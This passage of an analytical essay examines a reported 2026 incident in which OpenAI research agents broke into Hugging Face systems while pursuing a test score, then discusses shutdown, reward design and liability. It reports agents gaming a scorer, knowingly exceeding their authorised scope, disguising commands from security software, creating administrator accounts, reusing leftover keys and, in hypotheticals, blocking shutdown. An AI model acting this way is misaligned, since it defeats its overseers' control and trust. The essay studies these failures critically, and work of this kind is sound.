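Wijk and colleagues write that the attack "seemed primarily motivated" by finding out how the scorer worked, rather than by stealing answers. OpenAI instead writes that the agents "looked to cheat by finding the solutions online". Defense One (2026) paraphrases the investigators as saying that the agents mainly wanted to understand how to get the highest possible score. These aims are compatible, since answers and knowledge of the scorer can both raise a score, but they would lead to somewhat different behaviour.

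For direct evidence, the investigators took 100 agents that joined the attack in its busiest hour and had an AI model read their written reasoning and label their reasons for joining. An agent could have more than one reason.

| Reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| A solution to the task, or records of other attempts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or credentials in general | 66 |
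| Exploring whatever turned up | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Resetting the target program | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

The gap between 97 and 89 is too small to support the word "primarily". When the model also picked one main reason for each agent, it chose the scorer for about 60 and solutions or records for about 30. Wijk and colleagues admit that it was often unclear which of these applied, because an agent might seek another agent's records in order to learn about the scorer.

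The investigators also had no time to check the labels carefully. GPT-5.6 Sol did the labelling, and agents running on the same model had taken part in the attack. The investigators found that the labelling model often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reading about, and they couldn't rule out that it had misled them.

The order of events is better evidence that the agents were not only after the flags. They could calculate the flags within hours of starting the message board, so they would have had no reason to attack Hugging Face more than two days later if the flags were all they wanted. They were probably not looking for legitimate solutions either, which would have satisfied even a strict scorer, because many of them had already concluded that their tasks had none, and by 10 July most of the messages were about fooling the scorer. Attention to Hugging Face also fell after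 the agents had searched its systems and found little about scoring, although much of the drop must be due to so many runs ending suddenly.

Most of this can be described without the word "motivated", and so without deciding whether the agents had motives. The agents continued after they had the flags, their reasoning before they joined usually mentioned the scorer, and the attack grew out of work on getting past the scorer.

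"Primarily" implies that if the agents' instructions had accurately described the scorer, most of them would have submitted their flags and not attacked Hugging Face. It also implies that if they had instead learned that Hugging Face held no solutions, most would have attacked it anyway, as long as they still hoped to find out about the scorer. A tester could run both versions with fresh agents and count how many attacked. The investigators couldn't do this, because they had no access to the research model and OpenAI had deactivated it. The claim therefore rests partly on what the agents wrote, and models' written reasoning often omits things that influenced their answers.

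The word misleads readers who take it to exclude other causes. A person whose primary motive is money may not want to hurt anybody, and readers may assume the same of the agents. But two-thirds of the sampled agents also mentioned a general interest in infrastructure or credentials. An agent could look for information about the scorer and also collect any password it came across.

### Agents that ended their own runs

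Some of these agents agreed to try things that would probably ruin their own tasks or crash their own runs, although instrumental convergence would lead one to expect agents to try to keep running. The group needed these attempts to learn about the scorer or to test a trick. Quite a few agents volunteered, and others gave in to pressure. One message authorised an experiment only if the volunteer would accept "permadeath".

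Many of the volunteers had little budget left, or had already seen the flag and expected the scorer to disqualify them. One agent had a very large budget left but had also seen its flag. It hesitated, then wrote, "Our own utility maybe already near zero. Sacrifice rational." This fits the argument, because if continued operation is useful only for the task, an agent that expects to fail has no instrumental reason to continue. Such an agent doesn't want to survive "like we do", as Hinton put it.

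That explains why these agents had little to lose, but not why they helped, since nothing suggests that their own scores would improve when another agent passed. In their written reasoning, agents described the help as altruism towards their "peers". OpenAI attributes it to training that had rewarded collaboration. One could also treat the whole group as the agent, as Abel and colleagues' argument allows. The sacrifices then look like those of Boudry's honeybees, which die when they sting, because the group gave up a member and kept working on the scorer.

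The agents weren't consistently selfless, however. The agent that first proposed leaving behind a script to report on the scorer removed its own script minutes before submitting, because the risk to its task seemed too great. An observer who assumed that the agents cared only for themselves, or only for the group, would have misjudged some of them.

This result complicates predictions of behaviour at shutdown. One agent may be stopped without resistance while others use the messages it left behind to continue its work.

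### Rogue agents and unfinished tasks

The press has described the incident in very different ways. In late July, Fortune (2026) ran the heading "The AI didn’t know it was hacking, it was just completing a task". It quoted Adrien Carreira, a Hugging Face employee who worked on the company's investigation, as saying the agent "wasn’t trying to break things". Four weeks later, Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) called it a "rogue AI incident".

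The transcripts count against the July heading. The investigators found that agents often wrote that the attack was outside their task. One wrote, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra." Another noted that the attack was out of scope but went on, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." Someone who thinks machines know nothing can say instead that the agents produced a correct description of their limits and then exceeded them, but in either wording the problem was not a failure to register the limits.

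Such a description did occasionally change an agent's behaviour. One agent identified the activity as malicious and stayed out. Another proposed emailing the owner of a private dataset to ask for access, and asked the group for consent. A third objected that this would be social engineering, and the agent that had proposed it dropped the idea. The break-in continued even though the email had been rejected, which is hard to reconcile with any simple account of what the agents cared about. Between three and six agents considered alerting a human, but none did.

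People use "rogue" in two senses. A rogue trader exceeds the limits his bank has set, often to earn a bonus that the bank offers. A rogue spy has left the service and works for himself or for the other side. The agents were rogue in the first sense, because they did what their instructions ruled out to get the score that the test was built around. The July disclosures and the August reports contain no good evidence that the agents were rogue in the second sense, which is probably the one most readers know from films.

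Critics also object that calling an agent "rogue" suggests that everything around it was in order. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed several warnings and failed to act on them. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert, and staff traced the activity to agents that were using the package store as a message board. The staff on call advised that the test did not need to stop. A week later the agents' traffic brought the store down. OpenAI wiped the store, blocked the weaknesses it had found and resumed testing on 7 July. A new message board appeared the next day. Responsibility for these decisions is a separate question from what the agents were doing.

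OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes the models' actions as "misaligned with the goals of their assigned tasks". The computer security site CyberScoop reports that OpenAI considered the break-in a failure of alignment as much as of security. "Misaligned" is more precise than "rogue" and more worrying than "just completing a task", because the task was to exploit one particular weakness and the agents were trying to get the reward without doing that.

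People who know the details disagree about how alarmed to be. OpenAI calls the incident an "outlier scenario" that required impossible tasks, long-running agents and messages between them all at once. On the blog Planned Obsolescence, one of the outside investigators calls it "a major warning shot", and possibly the last one. Defense One quotes Cotra as saying that another jump like this "could put us in very dangerous territory".

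OpenAI's description of a rare coincidence is hard to reconcile with its own chronology, in which the agents had already built a message board and reached the internet in May, and taken administrator access to the package store in June. OpenAI is more convincing when it points out that its public products have safeguards these agents lacked, which would have flagged much of what they did. That limits what the incident implies about a customer's coding assistant. The point is less reassuring about the research systems where OpenAI tests its most capable models, because OpenAI switches safeguards off there.

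### Power for the task and power beyond it

Hadshar's sentence about the lack of convincing examples is now difficult to repeat. Administrator access and working credentials count as power even under a cautious definition. The agents worked for days to get them, in ways OpenAI had not intended, because they were pursuing a score by any means that seemed likely to work. They also took steps to keep their access. When OpenAI cleaned up its own systems in July, it removed 22 administrator accounts that models had created.

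Hundreds of agents gathered access only as a means to a minor goal, a passing score. A critic can point this out, but it is consistent with the argument from instrumental convergence, which claims only that agents will seek such things as a means to their goals. The incident doesn't answer Thorstad's objection, because the agents at Hugging Face came nowhere near taking control from humanity permanently. One of them even decided against deleting or restarting the company's machines because it judged the ethical risk too great.

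It is harder to say whether any of the agents sought power beyond the task. One sign would be an effort to hide from people. The agents worked hard to falsify their records, and about 7% of the transcripts contain commands that an agent successfully disguised. But the investigators found that nearly all of this was aimed at the automated scorer or at security software, with only rare and weak signs of hiding from humans. They couldn't be sure that their searches would have caught a subtler attempt. Some agents gathered access with no definite use in mind, and one wrote that general capabilities could be useful to its peers. That goes beyond any single agent's task, though perhaps not beyond the shared project of passing the test.

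A clearer sign would be an agent that kept access it no longer needed. ExploitGym can't show this, because an agent's run ends when it submits an answer. Most of the important agents probably never submitted one, since their runs stopped suddenly on 12 July. The investigation also did not examine whether the agents would have done something more harmful in other circumstances. A useful test would be to give agents a passing score partway through a long run and see whether they then hand back the passwords.

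On 19 July, in a separate test, agents running on a different OpenAI model came across keys and code that earlier agents had left in the package store. The new agents used them to regain administrator access, then took control of more of OpenAI's research systems. They could do this because the files were still there and they were able to use them. No agent had to survive from one test to the next or have a lasting aim.

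## What the observer-relative view changes in safety practice

People who hold the observer-relative view, that a machine's purposes exist only in somebody's description of it, should make many of the same safety decisions as their opponents. For example, if OpenAI had deleted the keys that earlier agents left in its package store, the agents of 19 July could not have used them to regain administrator access. That is a good reason to delete such keys, whatever one thinks about the agents' purposes. A few decisions do depend on the view, and several others seem to but actually depend on what the machine will do next.

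### Access and the off switch

Suppose a company lets an AI agent pay its suppliers. The bank refuses any payment above £500 from the agent and allows it at most 20 payments a day, so the agent can't lose more than £10,000 a day. That limit holds whether the agent misreads a decimal point, acts on a forged email, plays a character who embezzles, or gathers money because money helps with its task.

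Some people who deny that machines have purposes want limits of this kind. The neuroscientist Anil Seth objected to a widely read account of the Hugging Face break-in that described the agents as giddy with excitement, because he says agents don't feel, think or want anything. But Roberts, in *Why AI Isn’t Conscious*, reports that Seth also urged AI companies to "massively improve" their testing and containment. Seth complained, among other things, that describing agents in human terms distracts people from demanding safeguards. War on the Rocks' *Humanity’s Promethean Gap with AI* also warns against anthropomorphism, but argues that the technical explanation of the break-in is more troubling than a human one, because a system could conceal a shortcut from a grader without malice. The article urges defence establishments to act before swarms of agents enter chains of command.

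In *AI robots can go rogue*, the researcher Fazl Barez makes a similar case for robots that work near people, calling for safety layers that work even when the AI is wrong. Examples include a zone around each person that the robot's arms cannot enter and a physical emergency brake.

People can still disagree about how well to protect the brake. If they expect only ordinary faults, they may accept a stop command in the robot's own software. If the robot might have learned to keep going despite interruptions, the brake should be out of reach of its actions. This disagreement is about the robot's dispositions, and someone who thinks nothing has purposes could take either side.

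It also matters whether a limit is a barrier or only an instruction. *There are no “rogue” AI agents* (Higgins, 2026) discusses other incidents, disclosed in September, in which OpenAI's agents accessed Australian and US government databases after failing to complete their tasks. Higgins thinks the easy solution was for OpenAI to disallow hacking and tell the agents to find the information without entering private servers. That might have helped, but the agents that broke into Hugging Face did so despite instructions that ruled out such methods.

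The observer-relative view may matter when a machine pleads not to be shut down. In the film *2001: A Space Odyssey*, which Boudry discusses in Human Progress, the computer HAL 9000 tells the astronaut who is disconnecting it that it is afraid. HAL has already killed the rest of the crew, so the astronaut has a very good reason to continue, but if HAL really is afraid, there is also something to regret. Searle would say that running the right program isn't enough to make a computer afraid. Maturana and Varela's view doesn't settle whether there is anything to regret, because they also deny that dogs have purposes, and that doesn't imply that hurting a dog is harmless.

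### Predicting behaviour in new conditions

Limits on access cost money, since a clerk has to handle every payment the bank refuses. How strict the limits should be depends on how often the agent would otherwise do damage, but nobody can test every situation it will meet.

Suppose a tester interrupts an agent in 1,000 runs, each with an unfinished task and instructions that include a story about a rival system that is going to replace the agent. The agent blocks the interruption in 20 runs, or 2%. The company expects to interrupt the agent 100,000 times in ordinary use. The task will be unfinished in 50,000 of those cases, and only 100 of those 50,000 will also include a story about a rival. The company should expect about 1,000 blocked interruptions if an unfinished task is enough to produce blocking at the 2% rate, but about two if the story is also necessary.

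Both predictions fit the test equally well, and no theory of purpose helps choose between them. A follower of Maturana and Varela can say that the word "resisted" belongs to the observer's description, but the difference between 1,000 failures and two is not part of that description. Searle can say that the agent isn't conscious, but he still wouldn't know which number to expect. Someone convinced that the agent really wants to finish its work would also have to find out whether it would want this without the story.

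The company may have to act before it finds out. If each blocked interruption costs £5,000, two failures would cost £10,000 and 1,000 would cost £5 million. Moving the stop control out of the agent's reach for £50,000 would be worthwhile even if there were only a 5% chance of 1,000 failures and a 95% chance of two, since the expected loss without the change would be about £260,000. Someone who uses the projection objection to dismiss that 5% is making a prediction about the agent, and needs evidence for it.

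### What to demand of a test

The projection objection is most useful when people design tests. The tester here should have run all four combinations of the story and the unfinished task, each present or absent, to separate their effects. If the agent blocks 2% of interruptions when the task is unfinished and there is no story, the story isn't necessary for the blocking. A run without interruptions would also help, because an agent that often changes system settings anyway will sometimes change the one that controls shutdown.

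The tester should define the result in plain terms before looking at any transcripts. "The process was still running five minutes after the order" is better than "the agent resisted", because the second already includes an explanation. Heider and Simmel asked their second group what kind of person the large triangle was, which assumed that it was a person. An instruction to label an agent's motives for defying its operators similarly assumes that the agent had motives and defied them. The people or models that label transcripts should not know which version of the test each one comes from.

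Freire and colleagues recommend separating observable performance from claims about the capacities behind it. They suggest the term "agentic tool" for a system that can pursue specified goals with some autonomy but whose objectives and limits remain grounded in human design and use. The term avoids implying humanlike intentions, but it can imply too much human control, since nobody at OpenAI planned the agents' message boards.

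Critics are also right to ask for neutral prompts, although no prompt is entirely neutral. Even a dry list of duties may suggest a character, perhaps an obedient clerk, so a tester should try many wordings and check whether the result stays the same. Loaded prompts are useful too. Like crash tests, they show what happens in bad conditions, not how often those conditions occur. A bank that expects criminals to write to its agent needs to know what the agent does under the worst prompts they could send.

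People who explain results as role-play should likewise say in advance which changes to the story would make the behaviour stop. If they would call it role-play whatever happened, their explanation can't help a company decide where to use the agent.

### Putting shutdown into the objective

Boudry would build acceptance of shutdown into an AI's objective by giving it conditional, time-limited goals and zero reward for any resistance. He thinks an AI should be indifferent to being shut down by authorised people, so he rejects Isaac Asimov's Third Law of Robotics, which says that a robot must protect its own existence.

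The proposal depends on objectives shaping behaviour, since a penalty affects only a system that responds to penalties. This brings Boudry close to Bostrom and Russell, who also think that a badly chosen objective could lead a machine to resist shutdown. They still disagree about how easily designers can give a machine a better objective.

Suppose a warehouse robot earns 10 points for a full shift, or 4 if a supervisor stops it halfway. If it disables its off switch and nobody notices, it finishes the shift and earns 10, but if somebody notices, it gets 0. With a 50% chance of detection, disabling the switch earns 5 points on average, more than the 4 for stopping. The penalty makes stopping the better choice only if the chance of detection is above 60%, and it also means the robot scores more by concealing what it did.

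Setting a robot's reward to zero when it is caught resisting shutdown isn't always a penalty. If the robot loses a point for every late parcel and has reached −6, zero is an improvement, so it does best by resisting and getting caught. Designers could subtract 100 points instead, but then the robot might avoid anything a supervisor could mistake for resistance, such as warning that cutting the power now would drop a crate on somebody.

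Designers could also reward the robot for being stopped. If it gets 12 points for being stopped and 10 for finishing, it can score higher by driving at a worker until somebody stops it. If it gets exactly the points it would have got by continuing, which somebody has to estimate, it gains nothing by resisting or provoking a shutdown. But it also gains nothing by keeping the switch working, so it may let the switch break.

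Resistance to shutdown is hard to define. A robot that hides a fault may prevent a shutdown order without disobeying one. A program that starts a second copy of itself and then stops when told to has arguably obeyed. The word "authorised" is also a problem, because a robot that stops for anyone is easy to steal, while one that checks who is giving the order may wrongly reject a real supervisor.

An AI could resist its maker without anyone designing it to. Boudry's point that such a design would obviously be foolish therefore doesn't rule out resistance. *How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) traces an AI agent's goals to a mixture of its training text, the examples and rewards used in training, its developer's instructions, the user's request and the environment it works in. The paper compares training to scolding a puppy that urinates indoors. The puppy may learn only to stop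 urinating in the living room, and continue in the bedroom. Similarly, a model penalised for deleting one shutdown script might learn only to leave that script alone.

Boudry's proposal could still be useful. A clear instruction to allow shutdown eliminated Gemini's resistance in some tests, and a well-designed penalty might do more. But a company that uses such a penalty still needs to test the system and have a way to stop it.

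### Who answers for an agent's actions

Samuel traced every apparent intention of a machine to its programmer. He did so to show that machines were no threat, but his argument also suggests that the programmer should be responsible for what the machine does. Several critics in 2026 have focused on this responsibility. Higgins objects to the word "rogue" because it implies that an agent independently decided to do something prohibited, which lets the company avoid responsibility. He also objects to OpenAI's statement that its agents sent data to outside services "when they shouldn't have", because it blames the agents.

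Saying "the agent did it" draws attention away from the people who gave the agents access, but it doesn't make the company blameless. A farmer who leaves a gate open is still to blame if his bull charges walkers, and more so if he knew it was prone to charging people. Evidence that an agent has a dangerous disposition can likewise strengthen the case against the company that ran it.

Common Dreams' *If AI Commits a Crime, We Already Know Who to Charge* explains that the US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act makes it a crime to enter a protected computer intentionally or knowingly without permission. But prosecutors can't charge a program, and the company can say it had no idea what the program would do. California's AB 316 closes part of this gap in civil cases by barring people who developed, modified or used an AI from arguing in their defense that it acted autonomously. They can still argue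 that the AI didn't cause the harm, that they couldn't have foreseen it, or that somebody else was partly at fault. A company's earlier test results therefore matter a great deal, because they show what it could have foreseen.

A company may also try to avoid liability without calling its machine an agent. *Humans Have Rights. Machines Do Not* (Schneier, 2026) describes a lawsuit against Character.AI by the mother of a fourteen-year-old boy who killed himself after months of conversation with its chatbot. The company argued that users had a constitutional right to receive the chatbot's words as speech, and that the law on defective products didn't apply because the company provided a service. The judge accepted neither argument in May 2025. The ruling left open whether the company was liable, but the case shows why refusing to call machines agents isn't enough to make companies answer for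 harm.

### Penalties for the agents themselves

Arbel and his co-authors think that holding people liable won't be enough. They imagine a user in 2030 who lets an AI app speed up a home internet connection. The app starts 17 copies of itself and consults models from other companies, and one of these systems begins using a defence contractor's network without permission. When the FBI arrives three months later, some of the models no longer exist, and nobody can say which system made the decision or on whose behalf.

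"Thin" identification means connecting each AI action to a responsible human. "Thick" identification means sorting the AI systems themselves into lasting units with coherent goals, so that the law can penalise the right one. One argument for thick identification is an analogy with a Wal-Mart employee who goes on a murderous rampage. It may be right to hold Wal-Mart liable too, but a legal system that could never punish the employee would lack its most direct means of deterrence.

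As a solution, Arbel and colleagues propose the "A-corp", a company that humans own and AI systems run. It could hold property, make contracts and be sued, and its actions would be legally valid only with a secure digital certificate. If it harmed someone, it could lose money that its AI managers would otherwise have used for their goals. This uses instrumental convergence as a means of control, since a system that needs resources for nearly any goal should respond to the threat of losing them.

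The A-corp proposal anticipates the objection that it anthropomorphises AI. It uses "want" in "a purely behaviorist sense" and doesn't require AI to feel fear or satisfaction. This is a good answer to Searle. A fine can deter an A-corp by changing what it does, even if the fine doesn't hurt it. People would need to think an A-corp could suffer only if they wanted to punish it because it deserved to.

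For a fine to work, however, the systems must connect it with their own actions and change course because of it, in the real economy as well as in a test. Arbel and colleagues offer a simulation in which language models change their behaviour as legal payoffs change. That is useful evidence, but a model that plays a cautious businessman in a simulation may not stay cautious through a year of transactions. If the behaviour comes from a character that changes with the prompt, a fine in March may not affect the character the model plays in April.

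Arbel and colleagues expect competition to make the surviving A-corps' goals more coherent, because A-corps whose managers squander resources would run out of money and computing capacity and "die". Boudry's argument gives a reason to worry about this, because he thinks selection for survival is what would produce machines that resist being switched off. In reply to a related worry, Arbel and colleagues say the law could confiscate a badly behaved A-corp's assets and dissolve it. That would work as long as the A-corp held its resources where a court could reach them.

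Their question about which unit to count also matters for shutdown. If all copies of a model work towards the same end, the rest may have no reason to resist when one conversation is stopped, but if each conversation has its own task, stopping it ends that task. Anthropic has committed to preserving the weights of its models, partly because some models try to avoid shutdown. Arbel and colleagues point out that this won't work if the unit with the goals is a conversation or a swarm. Abel and colleagues could say that the choice of unit depends on a frame, but an operator can still find out which choice predicts resistance to shutdown.

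### Examining the purposes of the people involved

The second-order cyberneticians would have examined everyone in these disputes who describes the machine. In *Ethics and Second-Order Cybernetics*, von Foerster (1991) drew a moral consequence from the fact that a theory of observers also covers the theorist. In his view, ethics begins when someone sees that he is part of the world and can therefore only say "I shall", instead of telling others "Thou shalt" as if he were watching from outside.

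An engineer who reports that "the agent obtained the password" leaves out his own role. If he put the password in a file the agent could read because it saved him an afternoon's work, his report should say so. Von Foerster warned about people who avoid responsibility by saying they were only obeying orders, and a company can avoid it in a similar way by blaming its software.

He also distinguished decidable questions from undecidable ones. The rules of arithmetic determine whether 3,396,714 is divisible by 2, so nobody is free to choose the answer. He considered the origin of the universe undecidable because nobody witnessed it, so people who give an account of it have chosen their answer. He put this as a paradox: "Only those questions that are in principle undecidable, we can decide." Because people are free to choose how they answer such questions, they are responsible for the choice.

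He probably counted too much as undecidable. He thought it unknowable whether a murderer is insane, though a psychiatrist can at least test whether the man knows what day it is. But his distinction between what can and can't be decided is still helpful here. A tester can find out whether an agent blocks a stop order. If there is no way to find out whether the agent really wants to continue, a company that calls it "rogue" or "a mere tool" has chosen that description and should be ready to defend it.

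The management theorist Stafford Beer gave more practical advice with his maxim that the purpose of a system is what it does. He wrote that "a good observer will impute the purpose of the system from its actions", in a passage Quality Digest quotes. What the designers or managers say the system is for doesn't settle its purpose. If a company says its alarms exist to stop dangerous tests, but staff nearly always let the tests continue, an observer who follows Beer will doubt the company's account. One ignored alarm, such as OpenAI's in June, wouldn't establish such a pattern.

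The answer also depends on what the observer counts as the system, as with the trading program and its operator. If the system includes the staff and their deadlines, an agent's apparent escape may look like the ordinary result of the staff wanting a measurement quickly.

Beer's maxim is better as advice to compare what people say a system is for with what they allow it to keep doing than as a literal claim about purpose. A city's buses produce exhaust fumes every day, but the city doesn't run them for the fumes, and it would switch to clean buses if they cost the same. The maxim also doesn't show that an AI agent has an inner purpose for everything it does.

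### Losing influence without a power-seeking machine

Some harms can occur even if no AI is disposed to gather power. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Jan Kulveit and colleagues, describes one. It argues that economies, governments and cultures have served people partly because they needed people to take part. A government funded by taxes on wages has a strong reason to keep workers healthy and fairly content. That reason weakens if AI does most of the work and the revenue comes from the companies that own it, even when every AI does exactly what its owner asks.

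The changes could also reinforce one another. Companies that need fewer workers could gain money to influence politicians, who could then make it easier to replace workers. Each step might look sensible to the manager who takes it. The off switches would all work, but a city whose hospitals and power supply ran on AI could hardly use them without disrupting both.

Arbel and colleagues consider the objection that their A-corps might come to control much of the economy. They reply that the profits of automation may otherwise go to a few AI companies. Governments could tax A-corps and give the money to people who lose their jobs, and voters could keep AI out of critical sectors or limit the size of A-corps that haven't earned trust. These measures are sensible, but they depend on voters keeping the influence that Kulveit and colleagues expect them to lose. A government would probably have to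 adopt them while it still depended on its citizens for money and work.

The observer-relative view isn't reassuring here, because the argument doesn't depend on the machines having any purpose. Anyone who thinks AI is dangerous only if it wants power will overlook this danger, and so will anyone who tests only for resistance to shutdown.

| Decision | Does the observer-relative view change it? | What the decision depends on |
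|---|---|---|
| How much money and access to give an agent | No | The damage the access allows, and how likely it is |
| Whether to put the stop control out of its reach | No | Whether the agent might interfere with the control |
| Whether to use it in untested conditions | No | Which dispositions it has and what triggers them |
| How to test it | No, though the view helps testers notice loaded wording | Whether the test separates rival explanations |
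| Whether to penalise resistance in its objective | No | Whether training makes the system respond as intended |
| Whether its company should pay for harm | No | Causation, foreseeability and fault |
| Whether to fine an A-corp as a deterrent | No | Whether the systems that run it respond to losses |
| Whether an agent deserves blame | Yes, if blame requires purposes of its own | Whether it has such purposes |
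| Whether shutdown wrongs the machine | Yes, on Searle's version | Whether it is conscious |
| Whether to limit society's dependence on AI | No | How much influence people would lose |
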